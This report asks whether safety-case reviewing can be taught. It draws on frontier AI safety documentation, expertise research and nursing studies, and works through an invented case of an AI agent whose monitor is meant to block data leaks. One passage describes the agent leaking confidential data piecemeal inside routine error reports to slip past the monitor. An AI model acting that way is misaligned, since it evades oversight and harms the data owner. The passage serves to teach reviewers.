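# Whether safety review expertise can be taught or comes only with experience

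## What a safety reviewer judges

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it. A safety reviewer, who had no part in writing the case, decides whether it holds. The UK Ministry of Defence requires safety cases from its contractors, the US Food and Drug Administration asks for them from makers of infusion pumps, and international standards recommend them for road vehicles and railway electronics. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have begun to write similar documents, but hardly anyone has experience reviewing them. It therefore matters in practice whether newcomers can be taught the work or can learn it only by doing it for years.

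The definition of a safety case has changed little in its application to AI. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), written for independent safety assessors in British industry, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" and ties it to a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses nearly the same terms for frontier AI. Under either definition, a sound case for a pump on a hospital ward does not cover the same pump in a patient's home.

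*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. By September 2026 OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It said it was still building towards full safety cases. Under the same guidelines, a different team member looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer, as 卜淑情 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. In November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company also named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to examine its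 models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. In this report, both an inside dissenter and an outside organisation can be reviewers, though they depend on the developer to very different degrees.

### A small case and its reviewer

Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, maintain the software on its internal servers. The example is invented, and far smaller than any real case. The company writes:

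- Claim: the agent is safe enough to use on the company's internal servers.
- Supporting claim A: a monitor flags every attempt by the agent to send confidential data outside the company.
- Supporting claim B: the network blocks every flagged attempt before any data leave.
- Evidence: staff staged 200 such attempts, and the monitor flagged all 200.

The reviewer first has to work out what the company is claiming, which can be hard. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), the manual for a common way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, says that reviewers too often have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument. Here the argument is easy to find, but "the agent" could mean any version of it, and "use" could include a night shift with nobody watching. The words "safe enough" are less of a problem. The group allows a top claim to leave "safe" undefined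 because the argument supporting the claim gives the word its meaning.

A reviewer can check the structure in a minute or two. It doesn't take much insight to see that Claim B has no support, and the group suggests that software could run some of these checks.

The reviewer then judges whether the top claim follows from the supporting claims. *A Primer on Argument Assessment* (Holloway and Wasson, 2021), a NASA teaching text, advises the reviewer to assume that every supporting claim with its own argument is true and leave doubts about it for later. If A and B are both true, the agent leaks nothing, but it could still delete a database or break the software it is supposed to maintain. The top claim doesn't follow, because it is about safety in general and the supporting claims cover only one hazard. The company can add claims about the other hazards or narrow the top claim. Suppose the company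 narrows it to "the agent will not leak confidential data from the internal servers" and promises a test of claim B.

The reviewer still has to assess the 200 staged attempts, and asks for the test report to check that the test happened as described and on the current versions of the agent and the monitor. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group includes results from an earlier version among its examples of evidence that looks relevant but may not be. The reviewer also considers who invented the attempts. If the monitor's own engineers did, the test and the monitor are based on the same idea of what a leak looks like, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor catches leaks.

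If the monitor missed a fraction *p* of attempts, its chance of catching all 200 independent attempts would be (1 − *p*)^200, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. A perfect score is therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a monitor that misses one attempt in 67, so it does not establish Claim A, which covers every attempt. Even the 1.5% limit holds only if real attempts resemble the staged ones.

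Noticing what the company left out is harder for a reviewer than assessing what it wrote down. Someone who has watched agents on long tasks might wonder whether this one could send data out a few lines at a time inside routine error reports, none of which would look like a leak to the monitor. This is called a defeater, a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step of the argument or undermine its evidence. *Defeater Cards* (2026) lists unsupported inference steps and mismatches between evidence and claim as typical grounds for a defeater. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends searching the entire argument for defeaters.

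A defeater can contradict a claim or attack the reasoning that supports it, and the difference affects what the company has to repair. An incident record showing that the monitor missed a real leak last month would contradict claim A directly, which the SCSC group calls rebuttal. The error-report route does not dispute the test result but attacks the step from the result to the claim, which the group calls undercutting. The group's example is a driver travelling at 80 mph, who appears to be breaking the speed limit until we learn that the road is private.

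This search has no natural end. Almost all safety arguments are inductive, meaning that their premises make the conclusion probable without proving it, so a reviewer with enough ingenuity can always think of another way for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Reviewers have to judge which of these possibilities to pursue, because they would never approve anything if they pursued them all and would approve too much if they dropped them too easily. *Defeater Cards* asks for a written reason whenever someone dismisses a defeater, so that other people can check the dismissal, but the reviewer still has to decide which defeaters to dismiss.

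Last, a reviewer judges how much doubt is tolerable. In an example from Holloway and Wasson, Jeremiah picks a whole number from 1 to 20, and the argument concludes that the number is less than 12. If he is equally likely to pick any of them, the chance that the conclusion is true is 55%. That would meet the "more likely than not" standard of an American civil court but fall far short of the standard for a criminal conviction. The argument is the same in both courts, so whether it is adequate depends on a standard that has to come from outside it. Similarly, a miss rate of 1.5% might be acceptable if the servers hold canteen menus but unacceptable if they hold medical records.

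The ISA Working Group says a reviewer should decide how closely to examine a safety case based on how much harm the system could do and how likely the case is to contain serious errors. It warns against relying on the risk figure in the case, because a large risk may appear as a tiny one in a badly flawed case.

In the invented case, nobody has stated how much confidence the decision requires, so the reviewer cannot properly finish the review. Holloway and Wasson reach the same conclusion about one of their own exercises, which involves installing software on an aircraft.

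### Knowledge, method and judgment

The reviewer drew on knowledge of the technology, including what the monitor can see, how agents behave over long tasks, and which data are on the servers. The reviewer also had to know the review method, such as how to set aside doubts about the supporting claims while testing the inference, or how to work out what a clean run of 200 does and doesn't establish. Finally, the reviewer had to judge whether the evidence was enough and what was missing from the case. The ISA Working Group divides competence a little differently, into competence in the system, its setting, and the arguments and evidence typical of such cases. It separately requires that an assessor be competent to make judgments about safety.

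Hardly anyone disputes that people can learn the technology from courses, documents and colleagues. Reviewers can also rely on other people's knowledge of it. The ISA Working Group expects reviewers to explain in their plan how they will fill gaps in competence, for instance by bringing in specialists.

The method is teachable too. Holloway and Wasson break it into questions and supply 17 exercises with solutions. The first seven questions are about the form of an argument, and two reviewers should get the same answers to them. Holloway and Wasson report no trial of whether readers get better at reviewing, and they leave open whether the approach is usable in practice. But an instructor can demonstrate and mark a procedure that two people can follow to the same result.

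Deciding whether an argument gives enough confidence takes what they call "argumentation judgment", by analogy with engineering judgment. They suggest one aid, trying to think of plausible defeaters, but say that concrete guidance on how to acquire this judgment is beyond the scope of their introductory primer. Software tools had a similar limit when *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) surveyed them. They mostly checked structure and gave limited help with content and evidence. Newer methods that used language models to find defeaters had incomplete coverage and relied on human oversight. Language models have improved a great deal since, so this finding is dated.

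Knowledge and judgment are hard to separate. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group holds that a reviewer needs "extensive domain knowledge" to see that something is missing from an argument. If knowledge were all it took, a longer course would teach a good part of what passes for judgment, but it probably takes more. Plenty of engineers would agree, if asked, that data can leak through error reports. Thinking of this unprompted, while reading a tidy document about something else, seems to be a different ability, and the dispute is over whether that ability can be taught.

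### Two positions and a way to test them

On one view, an instructor can provide everything a trainee needs to develop judgment. The instructor collects flaws that past reviewers missed, plants similar ones in practice cases, has trainees commit to a verdict, and then shows them what they overlooked. These are called known-answer exercises because the organisers know the correct answer and can score trainees against it. A trainee could work through dozens in a few months. Ordinary practice may teach much more slowly, because a regulator can approve a weak case, see nothing go wrong for ten years, and take that as proof that the decision was good.

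The opposing view is that judgment grows only through years of real cases, because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. An experienced reviewer may sense that a case is weak well before being able to name the gap. Instructors can plant only the flaws they have thought of in an exercise, so trainees would practise finding only those. Exercises also tend to leave out parts of real reviews, such as a developer who pushes back or a thousand pages in which nothing is wrong.

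Holloway and Wasson point out that an aviation accident can show that an event everyone had dismissed as too unlikely does happen, after which reasoning that dismisses it is no longer acceptable. Either side could use this point. A reviewer who lived through the change may apply the lesson to cases that look quite different, but a newcomer can read the accident report in an afternoon. Only testing would show which of them would do better on the next case. Years in a job sharpen intuition only under certain conditions, which the next section covers.

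Interviews with practitioners offer weak evidence that the expertise comes from experience. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine people with six to 25 years of experience in fields such as medical devices, railways and aviation. The interviewees found the diagrams easy to read but thought that building a convincing argument took special skills and considerable experience, and the researchers listed a scarcity of experienced personnel among the main difficulties. The study is small and predates the recent work on frontier AI. Only two of the nine worked for a certifying agency, so it is mostly about writing cases rather than reviewing them. The interviewees also said that firms in sensitive industries share few real examples, which makes the skills harder to acquire. This fits the view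 that the expertise can be taught, since people may have had to learn from experience only because the teaching material could not be published.

In this report, judgment counts as trainable if trained people find more real flaws in safety cases, or make better-calibrated decisions about them, than comparable untrained people. Calibration is the match between confidence and results, so about 80% of the cases that a well-calibrated reviewer gives an 80% chance of holding do hold. The flaws have to be real because a trainee who objects to every line will catch every planted flaw but also object to many things that are not wrong. The groups have to be comparable because people who sign up for a course may already be good reviewers, so the best design assigns people to the training at random. The test cases should also contain flaws that the course did not cover, or the result may show only that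 trainees remember the course.

A higher score on a notation exam doesn't meet this standard, and neither does greater confidence. Evidence for the value of experience has to meet the same standard, by showing that veterans outperform newcomers with the same technical background. A course could also meet it even if its graduates performed well below veterans. Judgment would then be partly trainable, and experience would still improve it.

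Someone has to know the right answers, which can be difficult. In an exercise with planted flaws, the organisers know most of the answers, though a trainee may find another flaw that the organisers introduced by accident. In a real case, the right answer may not be known for years, and often it never is.

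## When experience produces sound judgment

Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about how far to trust experienced professionals. Some study people such as fire commanders, whose quick judgments are often right, while others study people such as clinical psychologists, whose confident judgments are often less accurate than a simple formula. Gary Klein admired experts and Daniel Kahneman doubted them, so they expected to disagree about many things. After several years of comparing their views, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) that they agreed on most of what mattered. They concluded that experience produces trustworthy intuition only where cues reliably predict what happens next and people have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Some parts of a safety reviewer's work meet both conditions, but the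 judgment that matters most, whether a system is safe enough, may meet neither.

### Admirers and sceptics of experts

Klein's field is naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people make decisions in real working conditions. It grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves, which mediocre players often never considered. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. Klein and his colleagues found that fire commanders also relied on recognition and usually thought of one plan rather than comparing several. Researchers in this field ask practitioners about particular incidents to find out which cues they used, often without being aware of them.

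Kahneman's field, heuristics and biases, studies mental shortcuts and the errors that come from them. Its doubts about experts go back to Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies comparing human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical models. The models used only part of the information the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every study. Kahneman read the book a year later, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he had got to know each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

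The two fields also grade experts differently. Klein's colleagues usually rely on the opinion of an expert's peers and treat the best practitioners as the standard. Kahneman's colleagues ask how well anyone could have done with the same information, and often use a statistical model to find out. An experienced clinician can therefore outperform every novice and still do worse than the model. A regulator choosing between a veteran reviewer and a newcomer needs to know which is better, but anyone deciding how much to rely on the finished review also needs to know how good the chosen reviewer is.

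### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein both accept Simon's account of skilled intuition. A situation supplies a cue, the cue brings back something from memory, and the memory contains the answer. In Simon's words, "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing much the same as someone who hears on the phone that a friend is tired, and neither may be able to say which cues they noticed. If this is right, tacit knowledge is knowledge of real cues, which a researcher could in principle identify and teach. Even when experts can't explain a judgment, other people may not need years of experience to learn to make it.

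Experience produces sound judgment only where there are reliable cues to learn. In a high-validity environment, observable cues reliably go with what happens next. Firefighting is a fairly high-validity environment because burning buildings probably give early signs that they are about to collapse. Share prices are very different, because if public information could predict a price rise, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same category as share prices. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated and experienced experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, which Kahneman and Klein blame on the task rather than the experts.

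A high-validity environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill shows over a long series of bets, and they can learn because each hand ends quickly and another follows. The amount of practice people need varies enormously. Children learn to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples, while chess masters need 10,000 hours of practice by one estimate. People can do some of their practice away from the job. Kahneman and Klein think experienced fire commanders have probably imagined many more fires than they have fought, over years of thinking and talking about them. A reviewer might similarly learn from cases other people reviewed.

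Practice can also make judgment worse when feedback is misleading. Robin Hogarth called such settings wicked environments. One of his examples is an early 20th-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

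Safety review has a milder form of this problem, since years without an accident can make a bad approval look right. A wrong rejection is just as hard to notice, because the system never runs and nobody learns it would have been safe.

### Uneven skill and misplaced confidence

James Shanteau's 1992 review, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, sorted professions by whether researchers had found real expertise in them. They had found it in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. The professions that did well tended to offer predictable outcomes, ample experience and good feedback. It also helped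 if the thing being judged did not change during the assessment.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning skill in some of a job's tasks but little or none in others, and they think most professionals have it. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as the money customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. One plausible reason is that an auditor can compare a figure with an invoice, while a well-hidden fraud may never be discovered. Auditing is probably the closest of these professions to safety review, since an auditor also checks an organisation's account of itself from outside.

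Klein was most interested in how experts handle the unfamiliar. A good physician may notice that a patient fits no known pattern and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Kahneman was more concerned about people who apply their knowledge to a task where it doesn't work, such as financial analysts who can judge a firm's commercial prospects and therefore think they can tell whether its shares are underpriced. Neither the analysts nor the people watching them can easily see where the analysts' skill ends. According to Kahneman and Klein, engineers and weather forecasters are better at knowing their limits, and have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Reviewers have much less of all three when they judge overall risk.

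People can't reliably judge the limits of their expertise by how confident they feel. A skilled intuition and a bad guess can feel the same, because people do not see where their intuitions come from. Their confidence often depends on whether the information is consistent rather than whether it is reliable, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can be very convincing. This is a particular danger for safety reviewers, who read documents that skilled people have written to be consistent.

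Confidence is only weakly related to accuracy. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, combined 36 studies covering 1,485 mental health clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between the two. They considered this better than earlier researchers had assumed, but differences in confidence still account for only about 2% of the differences in accuracy. The link was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments, as reviewers do. People in general are also overconfident. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90% confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

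### Human judgment against formulas

Many later studies have compared people with formulas, as Meehl did. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues collected 136 studies, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein use this collection as their main evidence on the subject. Mechanical judgment, which follows a fixed rule or formula, was more accurate in 63 of the studies and human judgment in 8. The other 65 showed no difference.

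Kahneman and Klein do not think this makes the professionals incompetent. Most of the tasks had weak or noisy cues, and the formulas were also often wrong. The formulas did better largely because they were consistent, while a person may judge the same case differently on two occasions. Lewis Goldberg showed how much consistency matters in a study of 29 clinicians, who used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores, then tested both the clinicians and the models on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

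Nobody could build a trustworthy formula for approving frontier AI safety cases today, because it would need a known list of relevant variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that don't change quickly. Reviewers can still make their work more consistent by asking the same questions about every case, which may help newcomers most. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from lists of the visible symptoms, or from both. Residents did better if they read the list before looking at the photograph, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list. A checklist could therefore help a new reviewer but hinder an experienced one, although the experiment didn't test how people review arguments.

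Kahneman and Klein felt differently about formulas, but both liked the premortem, an exercise Klein developed. The members of a project team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. The idea is that people can produce more criticisms of a plan if they treat its failure as certain. A reviewer could imagine that a company's AI agent has leaked confidential data, then ask how it happened. An instructor could teach this in an afternoon. But a longer list of criticisms isn't necessarily better, and Kahneman and Klein offer no trial testing whether the method helps people find more real flaws.

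### Do people improve with years of practice?

The largest body of evidence on this question is about doctors, and at first sight it is discouraging. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 evaluations of how performance varied with a doctor's age or years in practice. In 32 of them, performance declined with experience on every outcome. In another 13, it declined on some outcomes and showed no association on the others. Performance improved on every outcome in only one evaluation, and on some outcomes in one more.

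Most of these evaluations measured knowledge or adherence to standards, which are narrower than clinical judgment. Twelve tested knowledge, 43 checked whether doctors followed standards for diagnosis, prevention or treatment, and only seven looked at patients' health. Medical standards change, so a doctor who learned an older standard can score badly without having lost any skill. Less experienced doctors did better in all 12 tests of knowledge. The strongest of the health studies covered 39,007 heart attack patients and found that mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor's graduation, but the standard error was more than half as large as the estimate.

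Later research seems more favorable to experience. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covered 63 evaluations from studies published between 2004 and 2020. Twenty-seven found that quality rose with experience on at least some measures, 22 found no association and 14 found a decline. The clearest benefit was in safety, particularly in surgery. Counting results gives a small, weak study as much weight as a large, careful one, so neither review can show how much difference experience makes.

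*Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) also found a difference between surgery and other medicine. It reviewed 17 observational studies covering about 7.3 million people. Older surgeons' patients were generally less likely to die, though results for deaths around the time of the operation were inconsistent. The three studies of non-surgical care provided some evidence that younger doctors' patients were less likely to die. Surgeons often see quickly whether an operation has gone well, so Kahneman and Klein's account would predict that they learn more from experience. But surgeons with poor results may also leave the profession early, and older surgeons may choose different patients. Heybati and colleagues rated every study as having at least a moderate risk of bias.

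Some of the benefit of experience may come early. The US patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet summarises a study in which emergency physicians with more than 18 months of experience made fewer errors, while age made no difference. If safety review is similar, a reviewer's second year could matter much more than the twentieth.

Appraising research papers is closer to a safety reviewer's job. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, older doctors were worse at appraising abstracts. Doctors who had led research were better at recognising overstated conclusions, but they also tended to be too critical of sound abstracts. Writing abstracts may therefore have made them more suspicious as well as more perceptive, and a test containing only flawed abstracts could not have distinguished the two. These doctors may also have been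 better critics before they led any research.

Among mental health clinicians, experience improves judgment only a little. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that more experienced ones were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average experienced clinician is better than about 55% of less experienced ones. The analysis counted both education and clinical work as experience, and the effect was small for each, so it supports ordinary courses no more than years on the job.

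Experience may fail to produce sound judgment because years at work contain little real practice. Anders Ericsson and colleagues argued in 1993 that differences between experts largely reflect deliberate practice, meaning structured activity designed specifically to improve performance. Someone who spends years on easy cases may stop improving because the work no longer demands anything new. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) tested Ericsson's claim with 88 studies and 11,135 participants. According to corrected figures that the same researchers published in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020), the amount of deliberate practice accounted for 24% of the variation in performance in games, 23% in music and 20% in sports, but only 5% in education and 1% in professions.

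The figure for professions is weak evidence because it comes from seven results and 321 people. The comparison between predictable and unpredictable activities is more useful. Before the correction, practice accounted for 24% of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that practice works best in regular environments.

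Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies, saying they did not meet his criteria for deliberate practice. Hambrick and colleagues reply that he had used several of them as evidence for his own view, and that he kept changing his mind about whether a teacher has to design the practice. The teacher's role matters for reviewer training because a course in which an instructor plants flaws and corrects each trainee would meet even a strict definition, while many of the 88 studies may have measured something looser.

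These percentages don't show how much a particular person would gain from training. Hambrick and colleagues point out that everyone in a group could improve greatly with practice even if those who practised most were no better than the rest. In one early experiment, a student went from memorising seven random digits, which is typical, to 79 after more than 200 hours of training. The amount of practice people need can also vary widely. The chess players in one study who became masters needed anywhere from about 3,000 hours to more than 23,000. Trainee reviewers could differ as much, so a fixed number of years or cases would be a poor qualification for the job.

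### Expert judgment of accident risk

Safety reviewers face a difficulty most doctors don't, because the outcome they are trying to prevent is rare. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, asked whether experts can estimate the risk of major accidents better than other people. They drew on research from several disciplines and ran no experiment of their own. They considered three advantages experts might have: private information, such as knowledge of past failures; domain knowledge, meaning an understanding of the causes at work; and general forecasting skill.

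Private information helps very little. Major accidents are too rare to give experts a good sample, and past ones may not resemble the next. Insurance underwriters did only slightly better than lay people on questions about death rates in the general population, even though they dealt with these rates at work. When experts go beyond the available data, they give narrower ranges than lay people but are no more accurate.

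General forecasting skill is more promising, and forecasting tournaments have identified people who seem to have it. But the questions were mostly about news and politics, so Rae and Alexander could not rule out that the winners simply knew more about current affairs.

The best argument for experts is that they understand causes. Engineers can calculate how a loaded structure will behave or how a fire will spread because scientific principles connect a system's present state to its future state. This advantage is greatest when a few physical laws from one field cover the problem and smallest when nobody is sure what the model should include. However, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong has argued that a little domain knowledge improves forecasts but more adds nothing.

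Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgment plausibly deserves special standing, but only for well-understood local causal mechanisms. A network engineer can trace what happens when the monitor flags a connection by the company's AI agent and say whether the network will block it. The engineer can't work out in the same way how likely the agent is to cause serious harm over the next five years. Even for local mechanisms, the direct evidence is poor. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies comparing expert and lay judgments of risk and found that none measured accuracy. Experts may be better than these studies can show, though they disagreed with one another, which suggests that many of their estimates were wrong.

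Experience can't easily teach experts to estimate the risk of a safety-critical system, since people learn a skill only if they find out how well they did. Standards for these systems set target failure rates so low that nobody can demonstrate that a system meets them, even for the least critical class. According to Rae and Alexander, experts who put a number on such a risk are in practice endorsing the design and the process behind it. That judgment can still be useful, but it differs from measuring how dangerous the system is.

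Experts are also sensitive to how a problem is presented. If they receive a lot of detail about operator error and little about mechanical failure, they tend to concentrate on operator error, when they should be more uncertain about mechanical failure. A developer chooses what to describe in detail in its safety case, so it can steer a reviewer without intending to. Rae and Alexander suggest letting experts look for relevant information themselves, a habit reviewers could learn quickly if the developer allows it.

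### How much feedback a reviewer gets

An invented example shows how little a reviewer can learn from accidents. Suppose a reviewer handles 300 cases in a career and wrongly accepts 15 of them. Each of those 15 systems then has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident every year for 20 years. The expected number of accidents is:

15 systems × 20 years × 1/1,000 per year = 0.3

If the accidents are independent, about 74% of such reviewers (0.999^300) would never see an accident result from their mistakes. The rest would wait about ten years on average between the approval and the accident, and might have retired by then. Even a single accident wouldn't prove that the approval was wrong, because a system with an acceptable risk can also have one.

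Compare this reviewer with a better one who wrongly accepts only five cases, each with the same risk, and so has about a 90% chance of a clean record. Suppose an employer thinks a job applicant is equally likely to be either of the two. Learning that no accident followed the applicant's approvals should raise the chance that this is the better reviewer from 50% to only about 55%. An accident-free career is therefore very weak evidence of good judgment, both for the employer and for the reviewer.

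A group can learn much more than one person. A hundred reviewers with the weaker record would expect 30 accidents between them, which is enough to look for patterns if investigators connect the accidents to what the reviewers missed. But any one reviewer would learn almost all of what they learned from those accidents by reading or from colleagues, so when accidents are rare, even learning from experience depends mostly on teaching.

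Other parts of a review give faster feedback. The delays below are rough estimates for the case of the company's AI agent.

| What the reviewer judges | How a mistake could come to light | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each step of the argument follows | Another reader checks the logic | Minutes or hours |
| What the test results establish | Someone checks the test report and the statistics | Hours or days |
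| Whether a particular defeater is real | Engineers try it on a test system | Days or weeks |
| Whether the case leaves out a hazard | Another reviewer notices it, or an incident reveals it | Weeks, years or never |
| Whether the overall risk is acceptable | Many similar systems build up an accident record | Decades or never |

A reviewer who overlooks a logical gap can see the mistake as soon as a colleague points it out. Misread evidence is nearly as easy to correct. If a reviewer thinks 200 successful tests prove that a monitor never fails, a short calculation shows otherwise. People could become good at finding gaps and interpreting evidence through ordinary work, but only if someone checks what they do.

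Quick feedback can be misleading. If a reviewer raises a real defeater and the developer confidently explains it away, the reviewer may learn to stop raising objections of that kind. An experiment or a second reviewer would give better feedback than the developer's reply.

Omissions are harder to learn from, because a reviewer who misses a hazard usually has no reason to go back and look for it. Exercises can help if the instructor removes a hazard from the case and reveals it afterward. They can't give similar feedback on judgments of overall risk, because the instructor doesn't know the true risk of a real system any better than the trainee does.

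## Neonatal nurses: turning unspoken cues into a course

Since the 1980s Gary Klein and his colleagues have been trying to identify the cues that experts recognise and to teach them to beginners. The work began with fire commanders, but their best-known case concerns nurses who look after newborn babies.

### One plan at a time

According to Kahneman and Klein, Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco had expected the fire commanders they studied to compare two options rather than rely on one. In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, one option can be enough. A commander who arrives at a burning house recognises the kind of fire, and this brings a plausible plan to mind. The commander then imagines carrying out the plan in that particular house. If nothing goes wrong, the commander orders the crew to proceed. If something does, the commander adjusts the plan or, if there is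 no easy fix, drops it and tests the next most plausible one the same way. Researchers have since found the same pattern in system design, military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

The model describes how experts make decisions and doesn't recommend that they decide this way. Tallentire, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *Into the light*, an article on medical training, warn against reading it as a claim that good decisions always rest on quick intuition. A safety reviewer has days or weeks to compare several readings of a case. But thinking of a defeater in the first place looks a lot like the commander's recognition, and tracing how data might leak through an error report looks like the imagined run-through. The tracing is easy to demonstrate to a trainee, but thinking of a defeater is hard to teach because experts often can't say what prompted the thought.

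### The nurses' cues

Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit, a ward for premature and seriously ill newborns, could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses could not at first say. In a study published in 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter instead had them recount particular incidents, and identified a range of cues and patterns from their accounts. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so experience on an adult ward could have misled a nurse who relied on it.

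Crandall and Gamblian then confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and built a course to teach new nurses the early signs. (Their report is dated 1991, before the journal article on the original interviews.) According to Kahneman and Klein, the course spread widely among nurses.

No one seems to have published a test of whether the course helped anyone detect an infection sooner, and Kahneman and Klein mention none. According to the original study's grant description on the research-funding website Grantome, experienced and novice nurses would judge whether the resulting profile of nurses' decisions was valid and useful. The description did not mention patients' health. Confirmation at the second hospital also came from nurses, so it shows that nurses in two places agreed about the cues. Patient records would be needed to show that the cues appear more often in babies who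 later fall ill than in babies who don't.

The case is therefore good evidence that researchers can get unspoken knowledge into words and weaker evidence that the words can replace experience.

### How the interviews work

The researchers used the critical decision method, one of the interview techniques that psychologists call cognitive task analysis. Experts' explanations of their own decisions are unreliable, since people often give reasons that had little to do with what they did. In this method, the interviewer asks about one real event at a time. According to *Critical Decision Method*, a page on Gary Klein's website, the event should be out of the ordinary, because routine work demands little expert judgment. The same page dates the method to 1988, when Klein and his colleagues developed it in a project on fire commanders for the US Army.

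Militello, who worked for Klein's company, followed the method step by step in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (1995). The study was about necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease of premature babies in which part of the bowel dies. It kills 20–40% of the babies who get it, and its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system.

Each nurse first recalled a baby they had correctly suspected of having the disease. The nurse and interviewer drew a timeline of the incident and marked every point at which the nurse's view of the baby changed. The interviewer went back over those points and asked what the nurse had noticed, suspected and done at each. The nurse then recalled a case in which they had wrongly suspected the disease and one in which they had missed it. Each interview took one and a half to two hours.

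Militello collected 117 of these changes of view, an average of 3.8 per incident, from 19 nurses at three hospitals. Two people separately coded a sample and agreed well on which cues the nurses had mentioned, but only moderately on what the nurses had done. Textbooks already covered most of the individual signs, but not the order in which they appear or the combinations that matter. Militello summarised that order and those combinations roughly as follows.

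| Signs in the baby | What an experienced nurse does |
|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly or hidden blood in the stool | Begins to suspect the disease and looks for more bowel signs and for infection |
| Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity | Usually tells a doctor or the nurse in charge, who can stop feeds and examine the baby |
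| Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen or no bowel sounds | Calls a doctor immediately |

Nurses also read each sign against the particular baby. An odd value sent them to the chart to see whether something harmless explained it.

The method is attractive because a new nurse could learn this table in ten minutes. But one of the infection cues on Militello's full list is the "look of the baby". Experienced nurses know what that means, but a newcomer who reads it learns only that there is something to look for. Photographs or video might show more of it, and an experienced nurse might be able to point it out in person.

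The interviews also can't show how accurate the nurses were. Almost every early sign turns up at some point in most babies on the ward, so false alarms are an obvious risk. Militello asked about wrong hunches but gives no rate for them, and the nurses chose which incidents to describe.

Fourteen of the nurses had at least five years in neonatal intensive care, and their managers had nominated them as experts. The other five had one to three years. Militello was surprised that the two groups assessed babies in much the same way, and suggested that two years may be enough to learn how. If so, the skill comes from experience but doesn't take a whole career to learn. Five nurses are too few to settle this, though, and nurses who describe the same strategy in an interview can still differ in how well they carry it out.

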